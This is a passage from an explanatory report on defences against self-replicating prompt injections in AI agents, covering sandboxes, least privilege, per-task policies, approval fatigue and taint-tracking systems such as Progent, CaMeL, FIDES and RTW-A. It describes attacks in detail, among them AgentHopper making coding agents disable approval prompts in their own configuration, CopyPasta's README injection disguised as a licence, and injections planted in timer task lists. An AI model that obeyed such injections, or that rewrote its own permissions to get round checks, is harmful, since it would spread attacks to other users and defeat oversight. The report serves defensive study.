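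In the formula for R, the sandbox cuts *D* to one session but doesn't change *c* or *p*, so an outbreak can still grow. A sandbox that discards files also doesn't clean the mailbox, chat history or shared document that the injection came from. The next session may read the same injection and be infected again, so *D* can be longer than one session even if AGENTS.md is clean.

#### Settings that weaken the protection

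The result also depends on the owner's sandbox settings. OpenClaw's *Workspace access* page describes three options for the agent's workspace, the folder that holds AGENTS.md and the other instruction files. By default, the sandbox can't access this folder and uses a separate one. The second option lets the agent read the real folder but disables the tools for writing files. The third lets the agent read and write the real folder, so it could copy an injected prompt directly into AGENTS.md even with the sandbox on.

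Other settings have a similar effect. Owners can share additional folders with the sandbox, and the agent can write to these unless the owner marks them as read-only. OpenShell, an alternative to the Docker container, has a mode that copies the sandbox's workspace back to the host after every command. Owners can also allow some commands to run outside the sandbox. The "non-main" setting puts group chats in a sandbox but leaves the owner's main session on the host, and that session may well read email and web pages from strangers. According to *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026), an agent running on the host has the same privileges as the user and can reach its own program code, so an injection could in theory make it switch off its security features.

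Even a separate workspace may last longer than a session. OpenClaw now documents a default of one container and workspace for each agent, with clean-up after 24 idle hours or seven days in its example settings. An injection saved in that workspace could still be there for a later session to read. Zhang and colleagues write that the container and its contents disappear when the session ends, but they used a version from March 2026, and the defaults may have changed since. If the owner chooses a single container for all sandboxed sessions, agents can also reach one another's files, and a shared file could carry the injection between them.

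Docker promotes running both OpenClaw and its Gateway in a sandbox, with access to one workspace and filtered network connections. This protects the rest of the owner's computer better than sandboxing the tools alone. But if the instruction files are in that workspace, the agent can still rewrite and reload them. Preventing this also requires a boundary between the agent's tools and its instruction files.

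### Partial barriers in Hermes Agent

To test whether the attack depended on something specific to OpenClaw, Zhang and colleagues adapted it to Hermes Agent, which Nous Research developed separately. Like OpenClaw, Hermes loads instruction files and lets the model decide when to use a tool, but two differences make it harder to infect.

Its scanner, which checks skills against more than 65 rules before installation, blocked all three of the original attack tasks every time. After the researchers rewrote the tasks, the scanner let all three through without a warning. It never flagged the instruction to spread, which was in ordinary language and contained no suspicious code. Such a scanner checks for harmful commands, so a skill that only turns an agent into a carrier has a good chance of getting through.

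Hermes also loads just a short description of each skill at the start of a session. The agent reads the full text only when a conversation needs that skill, so an injection in that text may not run until much later, if at all.

Together, these barriers lowered the success rate for the skill route from 91 percent on OpenClaw to 57 percent on Hermes. The Hermes figure comes from 60 trials with Minimax-M2.5, the most vulnerable model on OpenClaw, so the rate might be lower with other models. The researchers couldn't test the web route because their test page was on a local network, and Hermes blocks local network addresses. That rule wouldn't block a page on the public internet.

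Hermes keeps a single SOUL.md for each machine, so an injection that gets into this file affects every Hermes session on that machine.

### How many owners turn the sandbox on

In April 2026, Zhang and colleagues collected the public OpenClaw configuration files on GitHub. After removing duplicates and files their software couldn't read, they had 82. None had the sandbox on and only three restricted commands, but 51 required a login to reach the agent. A login keeps strangers from giving the agent orders directly, but it doesn't stop an injection in a channel the agent already reads.

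The figure of zero may be too low. The researchers say they looked for a setting called "tools.sandbox". In OpenClaw's documentation, "agents.defaults.sandbox" turns the sandbox on, while "tools.sandbox" only determines which tools are available inside it. If they checked only that name, they could have missed owners who were using a sandbox. The current documentation is newer than the survey, though, so the setting may have been renamed since.

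Published files aren't a random sample of users. Many of the 82 were templates, and the researchers classed only 14 as coming from active deployments. None of those 14 used the sandbox, but the true share among active deployments could still be as high as 23 percent. Low use would be expected, though, because the sandbox is off unless the owner turns it on.

The team also examined 393 published SOUL.md templates. More than half contained no security rules at all. The paper is inconsistent about how many protect the agent's own files. According to one passage, fewer than five contain the strictest kind of rule, which forbids the agent to change these files at someone else's request, but according to another, none has a rule protecting them. Either way, at most about 1 percent of the templates have such a rule.

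Inconvenience is probably part of the explanation. One owner reported on GitHub that approving the agent's commands took 20 to 30 minutes a day, and relaxed the settings as a result. Zhang and colleagues recommend that OpenClaw turn on the sandbox by default.

### The cost of an agent that cannot keep what it writes

An agent that loses its files at the end of every session also loses the user's preferences, its notes on unfinished work and any skill it has installed. This doesn't matter for a one-off job, such as summarising a web page, but it removes one of the main reasons to use OpenClaw as a personal assistant.

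One compromise is to let the agent save harmless updates and refuse malicious ones. Wang, Tu and colleagues tested this by instructing the agent to be cautious about changing its memory, rule and persona files, and to wait for the owner's approval. They gave it malicious updates and a matching set of legitimate ones, such as a note of the company's refund policy. Without the instruction, all four models accepted every legitimate update.

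| Model | Malicious updates accepted, no protection | Malicious updates accepted, with protection | Legitimate updates accepted, with protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 92.6% | 16.8% | 13.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.4% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| Opus 4.6 | 68.4% | 3.2% | 10.0% |

On average, the share of malicious updates that the models accepted fell from 87 to 5 percent, but the share of legitimate ones fell from 100 to about 6 percent. The models hardly distinguished between the two, and Sonnet 4.5 even accepted slightly more of the malicious updates. An owner could presumably approve the legitimate changes one by one. That would recover most of what the agent lost, but it would take time, and frequent requests would tend to make the owner careless, as frequent false warnings do.

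The protection in this test was a written rule, not a lock on the files. It worked much better than the rules in *AgentWorm*, but the two studies used different models, and the attacks in *AgentWorm* could include further arguments after an agent refused. The rule also didn't cover skills, which may contain programs that run without the model reading them. Wang, Tu and colleagues tried other defences on Sonnet 4.5. With the strongest of these, a safety checklist, 63.8 percent of attacks that used a planted skill still succeeded.

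### Read-only and signed files

A better compromise is to make only the rarely changed files read-only. An agent may need to add to its memory every day, but its operating rules can stay the same for months, so the owner can lock AGENTS.md, SOUL.md and the skills and leave the memory writable. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* proposes this approach. OpenClaw already does something similar for skills by giving its sandbox read-only copies by default.

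The operating system or the sandbox has to enforce the restriction. If the agent runs under the owner's account with no sandbox, it can usually change the permissions back.

A digital signature lets the owner detect a change even if the agent can write to the file. The owner reviews the file and signs it with a private key, which produces a short code that depends on every character. Before each session, a program checks the file against this code using the matching public key. If anything has changed, the check fails, and the program can load the last signed version instead. This works only if the agent cannot use the private key or alter the checking program. Otherwise, an infected agent could sign its own changes or turn off the check.

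A signature shows that the owner approved a file, not that the file is safe. If the owner signs a long update without noticing an injected line, every later session will load that line as approved. A skill publisher's signature has the same limitation, because the publisher may be the attacker.

Memory is harder to protect because it has to change. An injection in the memory file can survive a restart even if AGENTS.md can't be changed. Developers can restrict memory entries to fixed types, such as a name or a meeting time, but this has the same drawback as the similar schemas for messages between agents. They can also give some sessions less access than others. OpenClaw's *Workspace access* page describes a mandatory sandbox for guests, in which the agent can read the shared workspace but not write to it. The owner's sessions can still save notes, but they remain exposed to whatever email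 and web pages the owner asks the agent to read.

Owners can also keep earlier versions of the files and restore them when needed. OpenClaw recommends storing the workspace in Git, which records saved changes, for this purpose. *Taming OpenClaw* describes saving checkpoints and watching for unexpected changes after a memory update, because some injections look harmless when the agent stores them and only reveal their effect when it retrieves them. Restoring a file shortens *D* if somebody notices the infection in time. It doesn't make the agent more resistant, so the agent may become infected again if it reads the original message, which may still be in the channel.

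## Limiting tools, recipients and permissions

Even an agent in a sandbox can usually answer its messages, and a reply can carry a self-replicating prompt. Developers can also limit what an agent sends, who receives it and how often. The program around the model enforces these limits, so they hold even when the model obeys an injection. They mainly lower *c*, the number of agents that an infected agent reaches.

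The principle behind them is least privilege: an agent should have only the access that its present task needs. A developer decides

- which tools the agent has at all
- which arguments each tool accepts, such as the folder it may search
- which recipients and websites the tools can reach
- how long each permission lasts
- who approves an action that the rules don't already allow.

OpenAI compares an AI agent to a customer service employee. The employer knows that some customers will lie to get a refund, so its software caps the amount instead of relying on the employee to spot every lie. OpenAI recommends asking what controls would apply to a person in the same job. Its engineers look for sources, which let an attacker influence the agent, and sinks, which are capabilities that become dangerous in the wrong context. For a self-replicating prompt, any ability to write output where another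 agent might read it is a sink.

### An email assistant, one permission at a time

Suppose an assistant works unattended with three tools, which let it read the user's mail, search the user's files and send mail to any address. Somebody emails it a self-replicating prompt. The table shows what happens if the developer removes or narrows only one permission.

| Change | Effect on the copying loop | Useful work lost |
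|---|---|---|
| No mail reading | The agent never reads the email (step 1), though a file could still carry the prompt | Summaries and replies |
| Mail from known senders only | Step 1 fails for a stranger's email but not for a copy from an infected contact | Enquiries from new people |
| No file search | No step fails, but the prompt can't steal files or arrive in one | Answers that need a document |
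| Drafts only, no sending | Step 4 waits for the user | Replies while the user is away |
| Replies to the sender only | Step 4 reaches only the address that the email came from | Forwarding, and writing to anyone else |
| Recipients inside the company only | Copies stay in the company | Mail to customers and suppliers |
| Five recipients a day | No step fails, but the spread slows down | Invitations and newsletters |
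| Sending permission ends with the task | Step 4 fails afterwards | Follow-up messages |

Removing file search limits theft, because the files hold the company's secrets. It does not stop the prompt from being copied, since the text to be copied is already in the email.

A list of known senders keeps out the attacker's first email. The list is least useful once an outbreak has begun, because each later copy comes from the real account of somebody the recipient knows.

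Limiting the assistant to replies works better, because a copy of the prompt then goes back to the account it came from, which is either the attacker's or already infected. But this depends on the assistant starting each conversation with a fresh context. If it retrieves older mail while writing, as the assistants in Morris II did, an injection from one sender can end up in a reply to someone else. Preventing that means giving up retrieval of old mail, one of the main reasons to have such an assistant.

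#### Limits on bulk sending

Schneier on Security's *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) describes an email assistant that an attacker tricks into forwarding the injection to every contact. If the user has 200 contacts and each has a 10 percent chance of infection, one mass mailing infects an average of 20. With a limit of five recipients a day, the assistant infects an average of one agent every two days. A daily limit therefore only slows the spread, and in this example the owner has less than two days to clean up before R reaches 1.

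A limit on outgoing email has to count recipients, because a single message can have 50 addresses. It should also count each member of a mailing list, since one address may deliver to a whole department.

#### Limits on websites

An agent without a mail tool may still be able to send information out by opening a web address that contains it. According to Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, Anthropic limited Claude's web tool to addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned. The rule also let the tool follow links on pages it had already opened, and Ayush Paul used this exception to extract a user's name, home city and employer. The mistake was in the rule, which the program had enforced as written, and Anthropic then removed the exception.

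OpenAI's Safe Url checks whether an agent is about to pass on something it learned in the conversation. If so, it either shows the user the information or blocks the action. OpenAI describes it as covering links, searches and bookmarks, which are different routes from a paragraph copied into an ordinary email reply.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison's well-known rule of thumb, from *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), is that an agent should not combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An attacker's text can make an agent with all three collect private data and send it out, but the theft fails if any one of them is missing.

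Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) uses a similar list. In a single session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- A: it processes untrustworthy input.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state, for example by editing a file or making a booking, or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three properties should work under supervision, such as a person's approval. It may switch properties during a session if the order is safe. For example, it can browse the web and then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

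A prompt that only copies itself needs an agent that reads untrusted input (A) and can communicate externally (C), but the agent doesn't need access to private data (B). An assistant that reads strangers' posts in a public forum and replies there, with no private data, lacks one part of the trifecta, and the Rule of Two allows it to run unsupervised. Yet an injection in one post can get the assistant to repeat it in a reply, where other people's agents will read it. Some of those agents may have private data, and the injection can include a task that does harm only when it reaches them.

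Willison points out in *New prompt injection papers* (2025) that the diagram for Meta's Agents Rule of Two marks untrusted input combined with the ability to change state as safe, although that combination can do harm without any private data. Meta says the rule targets the most serious consequences of prompt injection and is not sufficient against others, such as the spread of spam. It also presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege.

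The other two combinations offer more protection, though less than they seem to. An agent without C can't send or store a copy. But in Meta's example of an agent with A and B, an email assistant may still write to trusted recipients, who would normally include colleagues whose assistants read the message. In the example with B and C, the assistant reads mail only from trusted senders, such as close friends, so it wouldn't read the attacker's email but would read a copy sent by a friend's infected assistant.

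The trifecta doesn't cover Håkon Måløy's attack on Copilot for Word, because the agent didn't have to communicate with anyone outside. Copilot saved the injection in a new document, which a person then shared. Saving a document changes state, so it falls under property C of Meta's Rule of Two. Copilot could also search the user's OneDrive, so the rule would have required supervision. However, a supervisor could easily have missed the injection, which was white text on a white page.

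### Rules for each task

Fixed permissions have to cover everything a user might ask for in a month, so they are nearly always too broad for the job at hand. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a program that gives an agent a new set of permissions for every task and checks each tool call against them. Each rule names a tool, says whether it allows or forbids the call, and sets conditions on the arguments. A rule for the email assistant could be

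allow send_email when recipient in [Ana, Ben]

Conditions can also compare numbers, match patterns or test the length of a list, so a rule can allow at most three recipients per message. But each condition checks only the current call, so the agent could still send a hundred messages with three recipients each. Limiting the day's total would need a separate counter.

When the agent calls a tool, Progent proceeds as follows:

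1. It collects the rules for that tool and looks at those that forbid something first.
2. If the call meets the conditions of a forbidding rule, Progent blocks it.
3. If no forbidding rule applies and the call meets the conditions of an allowing rule, the tool runs.
4. If no rule applies, Progent blocks the call.

When Progent blocks a call, it can stop the agent, ask the user, or return an error message so that the agent can continue another way. The check doesn't use a language model, so the same call under the same rules always produces the same result.

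#### When a model writes the rules

Few users would write rules for every request, so a language model writes them. It drafts the first policy from the request and the list of tools, without any outside data. In one example in *Progent*, the user asks the agent to do whatever an email from Alice says. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The email is a to-do list that asks for a summary of recent mail in the user's Slack account, so the agent needs further permissions.

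The difficulty is that an attacker's email can ask for permissions in the same way. Progent therefore compares every proposed policy with the current one. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ is a narrowing when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

and otherwise an expansion. An SMT solver, a program that decides whether any values satisfy a set of logical conditions, looks for a call that P′ allows and P does not. If there is none, Progent adopts P′ automatically. An expansion needs approval, from a person or from a rule set in advance.

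In the example, letting the agent read mail and post to Slack expands its permissions. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, limiting posts to that name narrows them. One of the recent emails contains an injection that tells the agent to forward the inbox to a stranger. Progent blocks the call because no rule allows the agent to send email. If the injection also causes the model that writes the rules to add one allowing it, the new permission still needs approval.

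#### What the tests measured

When GPT-4o both acted as the agent and wrote the rules, Progent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9 to 1.0 percent. On ASB, another benchmark for prompt injection, the rate fell from 70.3 to 3.9 percent. The agents completed about as many user tasks as without Progent. Most of the remaining failures on ASB involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones.

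In these tests, Progent approved every expansion automatically, to simulate a careless user. The low rates are therefore due mostly to the sensible rules the model wrote, and not to the solver, which only sorts the changes. The first policy, without any updates, cut the rate on AgentDojo to 2.5 percent. The rate was zero with a person reviewing the first policy and each expansion, but the researchers assumed that the reviewer would reject any malicious address. Only 6 percent of updates were expansions, so a reviewer would see few requests.

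Shi and colleagues also tried three adaptive attacks on Progent. Two told the model to loosen the rules, and these raised the success rate only slightly, even with every expansion still approved. Like PromptArmor, Progent withstood the third, a search program called AgentVigil. Nobody appears to have tested Progent against the stronger search and the human competitors that broke the twelve defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*.

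*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent because people make mistakes when they write policies by hand, and because hostile tool results may lead the update mechanism to relax the rules. The solver prevents the second problem only if whoever approves expansions is careful. The paper also points out, as Shi and colleagues do, that Progent controls only tool calls, so it doesn't stop attacks that merely change the agent's text output. Text inside a tool call can also carry an injection. Progent's rules can check this text, for example by matching patterns, but in the Slack example the final rule lets the agent post anything to the user's account. An injection with an instruction to include it in the summary would pass that rule, and could spread if another agent read that account.

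In another test, on a team of a coordinator and six specialised agents, Progent stopped more than 95 percent of the attacks that succeeded without it. It treated the team as a single unit, so the result is weak evidence about whether an injection could pass from one member to another.

### Coding agents that change their own settings

Permissions don't protect a system if the agent can edit them. Security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated this in 2025 with an experimental virus for coding agents, described in Embrace The Red's *AgentHopper*. The virus spreads through Git repositories, the shared folders where programmers keep their code and its history. An injection in a repository takes over the agent of a developer who works on it. The agent then downloads and runs a program that puts the injection into the developer's other repositories and uploads them to GitHub. Colleagues who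 download the code expose their own agents to the injection, even if those agents are different products.

The same injected text worked on GitHub Copilot, Amp Code, Amazon Q Developer and AWS Kiro. In Copilot, Amp and Kiro, the agent could write to its own configuration file. The injection made Copilot turn off requests for approval, Kiro allow all commands, and Amp add a new tool that the attacker controlled. The attack on Amazon Q required no change of settings, because one of the commands the agent could already run could start other programs.

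AgentHopper gets in by prompt injection through the agent, but an ordinary program does the copying, so the model doesn't have to reproduce the text accurately. Rehberger ran it only on his own repositories, with a safety switch that required confirmation before each infection.

All four vendors fixed the flaws he used, but heise online's *39C3*, a report on a talk he gave about coding agents, says the fundamental problem remains. He advises developers to limit agents' privileges, use a sandbox, and make uploading harder. With branch protection, GitHub refuses changes to the main version of the code until they meet conditions such as a colleague's review. A passphrase on the key that authorises uploads stops a program from using the key unnoticed. Both measures interrupt step 4 at a point the agent doesn't control.

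Yeung (2025), in *Prompts Gone Viral*, demonstrated a simpler attack called CopyPasta for the security company HiddenLayer. The injected prompt is hidden in a comment in a project's README file and disguised as a software licence that has to appear in every file. When Yeung asked the coding agent Cursor to create a project from an infected template, it copied the injection into the new README and added the attacker's line of code. Windsurf, Kiro and Aider also copied the injection.

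CopyPasta copies itself without changing settings or downloading a program. It needs only permission to read and edit project files, which every coding agent needs. This makes it hard to fix, and Yeung reports no fix from any vendor. He notes that the attack is easy to notice because it alters many files at once, and that some of the agents display the comment to the user. He gives no success rates, and his example shows a single copy rather than a chain of them.

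### Human approval

Yeung argues that Morris II fell short in practice because people usually check an email before their assistant sends it. That protection depends on what the person sees. An approval request that reads "Send reply to Ben?" doesn't show the email's text. Showing the full draft is better, but the injection may be in the quoted correspondence below it or in formatting that the screen doesn't show. A useful request would show every recipient and the complete text, reveal hidden parts and mark copied passages.

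People also stop reading approval requests. Anthropic studied this with its coding agent, Claude Code, which used to ask before running most commands. According to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97 percent of the requests. Most of those commands were probably harmless, so Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to work on coding tasks and replaced one request in each session with an obviously dangerous command. 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

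If people caught 13.6 percent of infected emails, an R of 5 would fall to about 4.3. The real catch rate could be higher, because the testers worked in an artificial environment where they had nothing of their own to lose, and people may read a letter in their own name more carefully than a command. It could also be lower, because a quoted paragraph looks much less alarming than a dangerous command.

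Anthropic published these numbers to explain why it was replacing most requests with an automated check, which blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Willison accepts that the check is better than constant requests but wants independent confirmation, and notes that it missed 11 percent. Later that month he reported that Rehberger had found an attack on the check, which Rehberger said worked 80 percent of the time. Willison and Rehberger both recommend restricting what the agent can reach.

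Asking users for approval less often probably helps. Claude Code's users rejected 39 percent of its plans, compared with 3 percent of individual requests. Many of those rejections must have been about taste, not safety, but they show that people were reading the plans. An email assistant could send routine replies by itself and ask only before it writes to a new address or to more than, say, five people. This would catch the mass mailing that Schneier on Security describes, but not a prompt that spreads through ordinary replies.

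OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* advises users to give specific instructions and to check the details before confirming an action. An instruction such as "Review my emails and take whatever action is needed" gives an attacker far more opportunity than a request to answer one message.

### When the task needs the same permission

Least privilege removes access that a task doesn't need. Someone who asks an assistant to answer Ben's email has to let it read the email and write to Ben, and a self-replicating prompt in that email can spread with that access alone. The legitimate reply and the infected one use the same tool, recipient and permission. Shi and colleagues say that Progent can't stop such attacks. In the *AgentWorm* tests, agents that had lost access to their commands kept infecting others through ordinary replies.

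Tighter rules don't always help, because some tasks, such as following a README file, require the agent to take instructions from what it reads. Wang and colleagues tested defences on such tasks and found that some strict limits on an agent's actions caused refusals so early that the agent was useless for complex work.

How much an attacker can still do under these limits depends on the assistant's job. An assistant that only books meetings can work without free text, and one that files invoices doesn't need to write to anyone. But an assistant that corresponds with people has to send them prose. Separating a harmful paragraph from a useful one would require a record of where the paragraph came from, which a list of permitted tools and recipients doesn't provide.

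## Tracking untrusted text through the agent

The program that runs an agent can label each piece of text by origin, copy the label to everything derived from that text, and refuse risky actions that depend on an untrusted source. Researchers call the label a taint and the method taint tracking, or information-flow control. Labels let the program allow an email that the user asked for but refuse the same email when a stranger's message prompted it, whereas a list of permitted tools can only allow or forbid sending email for the whole task.

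### Labels and policies

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe FIDES, a Microsoft research system that uses two kinds of label. An integrity label marks data as trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and anything derived from both counts as untrusted. A confidentiality label lists the people who may read the data. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and David another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both. If ⊔ stands for combining two labels, then

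T ⊔ U = U and {Ana, Ben, Carla} ⊔ {Ben, Carla, David} = {Ben, Carla}

Before every tool call, ordinary code compares the labels with a policy. One rule allows a consequential action, such as a bank transfer, only if nothing untrusted influenced it. Another allows a message only if every recipient is permitted to read its contents. Developers can require either rule or both for a given tool.

Passing labels through a language model is the hard part, because the model can draw on its entire context for each sentence it writes, and the program can't easily tell which parts influenced the result. It is safest to assume that all of them did. Under that assumption, once an agent has read one email from a stranger, everything it writes afterwards is untrusted, and it can no longer take any action that requires trust. When Costa and colleagues applied their policies to an otherwise ordinary agent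 running on GPT-4o, it completed 37 percent of office tasks, down from 75 percent, and 20 percent of Slack tasks, down from 93 percent.

### CaMeL: one model plans, another reads

An agent can avoid most of this loss if the model that makes the decisions never receives the untrusted text. In 2023 Willison proposed splitting the work between a planner, which receives only the user's request, and a reader, which processes untrusted text but has no tools. CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) adds labels and policies to this design.

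Suppose a user asks an assistant to send the project notes to the workshop organiser whom Ben names in his latest email. CaMeL would handle the request as follows:

1. The planner reads the request and the descriptions of the tools, then writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program fetches Ben's email, has the reader find the organiser's address in it, fetches the notes, and sends them to that address.
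2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It stores Ben's email in a variable that the planner never sees, and labels it with its source and permitted readers.
3. The reader finds the address, and the interpreter stores it with the labels of the email it came from.
4. The interpreter fetches the notes, which only members of the project may read.
5. Before sending anything, the interpreter gives the planned call, its arguments and their labels to a policy, a function that returns "allow" or "deny". If the address belongs to a member of the project, the email goes out.

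An injection in Ben's email could tell the reader to delete the user's files, but the reader can't delete anything and the program contains no line that does. The injection can still change the value of a variable, for example by getting the reader to return the attacker's address. *CaMeLoT* (2026) points out that separating the two models doesn't prevent this. The policy stops the notes from being sent to that address, because the attacker isn't among the people allowed to read them.

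#### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) credits CaMeL with stopping nearly all attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark while keeping task performance comparable. Tests from 2026 confirm the security, but the performance looks much worse. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of 97 tasks without an attack. In *Kairos* (2026), which ran CaMeL with its policies on, it completed 38 percent of tasks with one model and 40 percent with another, with average attack success rates of 0.2 and 0.4 percent. Progent, which writes rules for each task, completed 78 and 82 percent in the same test, but 11.5 and 5.4 percent of attacks succeeded against it.

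Rewriting the attack doesn't seem to help attackers much against CaMeL. *AutoDojo* (2026) compared fixed attacks with adaptive ones, and adaptation raised the success rate by at most 1.5 percentage points with DeepSeek-v4-Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.4-mini.

CaMeL fails many tasks because its planner has to write the whole program before it sees any data. An ordinary agent can add a step after looking at a result, but CaMeL's planner has to include that step from the start. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, found that this caused most of the failures in their tests. The planner also needs the format of each tool's results in advance, which AgentDojo's descriptions leave out. Peters-Gill and colleagues added this information, and a test without it would make CaMeL look worse than it is. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*,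 report that turning on CaMeL's policies also reduced completion, halving the share of AgentDojo's banking tasks that it completed.

Garby and colleagues also found gaps in the tracking. CaMeL updates a variable's label only when it runs a line that changes the variable, so a program can reveal a secret by leaving a variable unchanged. Suppose a variable starts as "yes" with a public label, and the program changes it to "no" unless an account holds more than a certain sum. If the account holds more, the variable stays "yes" and keeps its public label. A later line can then send an email only if the variable is "yes", and receiving that email reveals that the account holds more than that sum. Each leak reveals only one yes or no, but CaMeL's software retries failed programs without tracking what the failures reveal, so an attacker could extract a whole secret one piece at a time. A self-replicating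 prompt has to move whole paragraphs, so these leaks probably matter more for theft than for spread.

### FIDES: deciding one step at a time

FIDES also hides untrusted text in variables, but its planner chooses one action at a time instead of writing the whole program first. Suppose a user asks it to check three emails for a meeting request and create a calendar entry if there is one. The planner has the reader answer yes or no and uses that answer to decide whether to create an entry. If so, the reader extracts the meeting details into another variable, which goes to the calendar without the planner seeing its contents.

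A yes or no is too short to contain an injection, so a policy can let the planner act on it. But *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) points out that a planner with unlimited yes-or-no questions could eventually reconstruct a hidden text. Its adaptation of FIDES for agents that operate a computer screen therefore limits the number of steps. The original FIDES planner can also open a variable and read the full text, but its context then becomes untrusted and it can no longer take consequential actions.

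Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, leaving out the fixed-form answers. They checked the benchmark's verdicts by hand before counting the successful injections shown in the attack column.

| Agent | Office tasks completed | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policies | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% | 152 |
| Ordinary agent with policies | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% | 0 |
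| FIDES, no policies | 64% | 50% | 65% | 64% | 21 |
| FIDES with policies | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% | 0 |

Hiding text without enforcing a policy still let 21 attacks through, because the planner could open a variable and follow any instructions in it. With the policies on, FIDES could still complete far more of the office and Slack tasks than the ordinary agent, but fewer of the travel tasks. A better model improved the results, and with OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 16 percent more tasks on average than the ordinary agent under the same policies.

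*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) argues that such comparisons are unfair to label tracking. Developers usually make a deployed ordinary agent ask a person before consequential actions, but in benchmarks it acts freely. With labels, the agent can ask only when an action would break the policy. The researchers extended FIDES by telling the planner about the labels and rules so that it could avoid unnecessary violations. On AgentDojo, the new version completed up to 9 percent more tasks than FIDES without human help and reduced approvals by a factor of up to 1.9.

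The planner can also ask the user to endorse a text, which changes its label to trusted. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. The user has to read the whole email carefully first, because endorsing it would also make any injection in it trusted.

### A worm that spreads on a timer

CaMeL and FIDES track text through one task. An agent with persistent files also needs labels that last between sessions, since an injection can sit in a file for days before a model reads it again. For *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, Zha and Wang wrote a program that searches an agent framework's source code for files that the agent can change and that later end up in the model's context. It found 31 such files in three open-source frameworks (11, 12 and 8). Zha and Wang withheld the frameworks' names while the maintainers worked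 on fixes.

The frameworks load 26 of the carriers into the part of the context reserved for the user's requests and five into the developer's part. Models obeyed injections in the user's part more often, though Zha and Wang give no rates. They suggest that a model treats text in the user's part as a direct request and text in the developer's part as background, and that it gives extra weight to whatever comes just before its answer.

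The most useful carrier for an attacker was a list of tasks that the agent checks on a timer. One message in a shared channel gets the agent to write the injection into this list. The next time the timer goes off, the agent loads the list and posts a message containing the injection, and other agents in the channel do the same, all without a person having to open or approve anything.

The injection spread over three hops within each framework. It also spread over three hops between agents on different frameworks, without being adapted to any of them. In other tests, an infected agent without permission to run commands got a more privileged agent to run them, and an infected agent sent out files from its workspace. The timer largely determines how fast the injection spreads, so Zha and Wang expect that an injection could reach every connected agent within minutes if the intervals are short.

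The attack succeeded every time with GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the paper doesn't give the number of trials. Both are small models that their makers have since replaced, so this result is weak evidence about current models. The 31 carriers are stronger evidence because they come from the design of the frameworks and would still be there with a better model.

#### Injections that survive a summary

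Agents often summarise messages before passing them on, which could remove the instructions that an injection needs. Zha and Wang used language models to search for texts that still work after being summarised and paraphrased. These texts kept their instructions to persist and spread more often than ordinary injections did, although their exact wording still tended to be lost. The paper gives no figures for this trend. Taint tracking would still cover such a summary, unlike a guardrail that looks for copied wording, because the summary inherits the original's label.

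#### The permission test

Zha and Wang also removed permissions from the agents in one of the frameworks to see which would stop the attack.

| Permissions | Injection persists | Injection spreads |
|---|---|---|
| File writing and messaging | Yes | Yes |
| File writing only | Yes | No |
| Messaging only | No | Yes |
| Neither | No | No |

An agent that couldn't write files still passed the injection on in its messages. Only the agent that could neither write files nor send messages resisted completely, and it could no longer do its normal work. The results are only yes or no, so they don't show how much losing file access slowed the spread. Zha and Wang conclude that permissions can't distinguish legitimate tool use from tool use caused by an attacker.

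### RTW-A: breaking the chain between writing and acting

Their defence, RTW-A, therefore targets a sequence of events:

W(f) ≺ R(f) ≺ A

Here *W(f)* is the writing of tainted text to a file *f*, *R(f)* is a later read that brings the text into a model's context, *A* is a high-risk action, and ≺ means "happens before". High-risk actions include sending messages, running commands and changing memory or instruction files. If a program checks a file and reports only whether it is valid, the check doesn't count as a read, because the text never reaches the model.

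RTW-A has four layers, each for a different kind of text:

- **Instruction files.** The agent can't change them. Updates have to come from an administrator, for example with a digital signature.
- **Working files.** The agent can write to them, but the software won't load a tainted file into a model that has permission for high-risk actions.
- **Memory.** New notes go into a holding area that the model doesn't load. Ordinary code moves a note into trusted memory only if it follows a fixed form, comes from an approved source, and meets limits on its scope, authority and lifetime. Free-form instructions don't qualify.
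- **Outside text.** The model can read emails, web pages and messages from other agents, but it then loses its high-risk permissions. It gets them back after a fresh start or a check by something other than the model.

Zha and Wang prove that an attacker's text can't complete the chain, over any number of files or agents. In plain steps, the argument is:

1. Suppose an attacker's text has led an agent to take a high-risk action. The text must first have reached the model through a read.
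2. If an agent had stored the text in a file, that file was tainted, so the software would have refused the read.
3. If the text came directly from outside, reading it cost the model its high-risk permissions, so the software would have refused the action.
4. Rewriting the text doesn't help the attacker, because everything the model writes after an untrusted read is tainted as well. The next read of that output falls under step 2 or 3.

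The proof is short because the rules forbid the very sequence it shows to be impossible. The proof's value depends on whether a working system can meet its assumptions.

### Testing the assumptions

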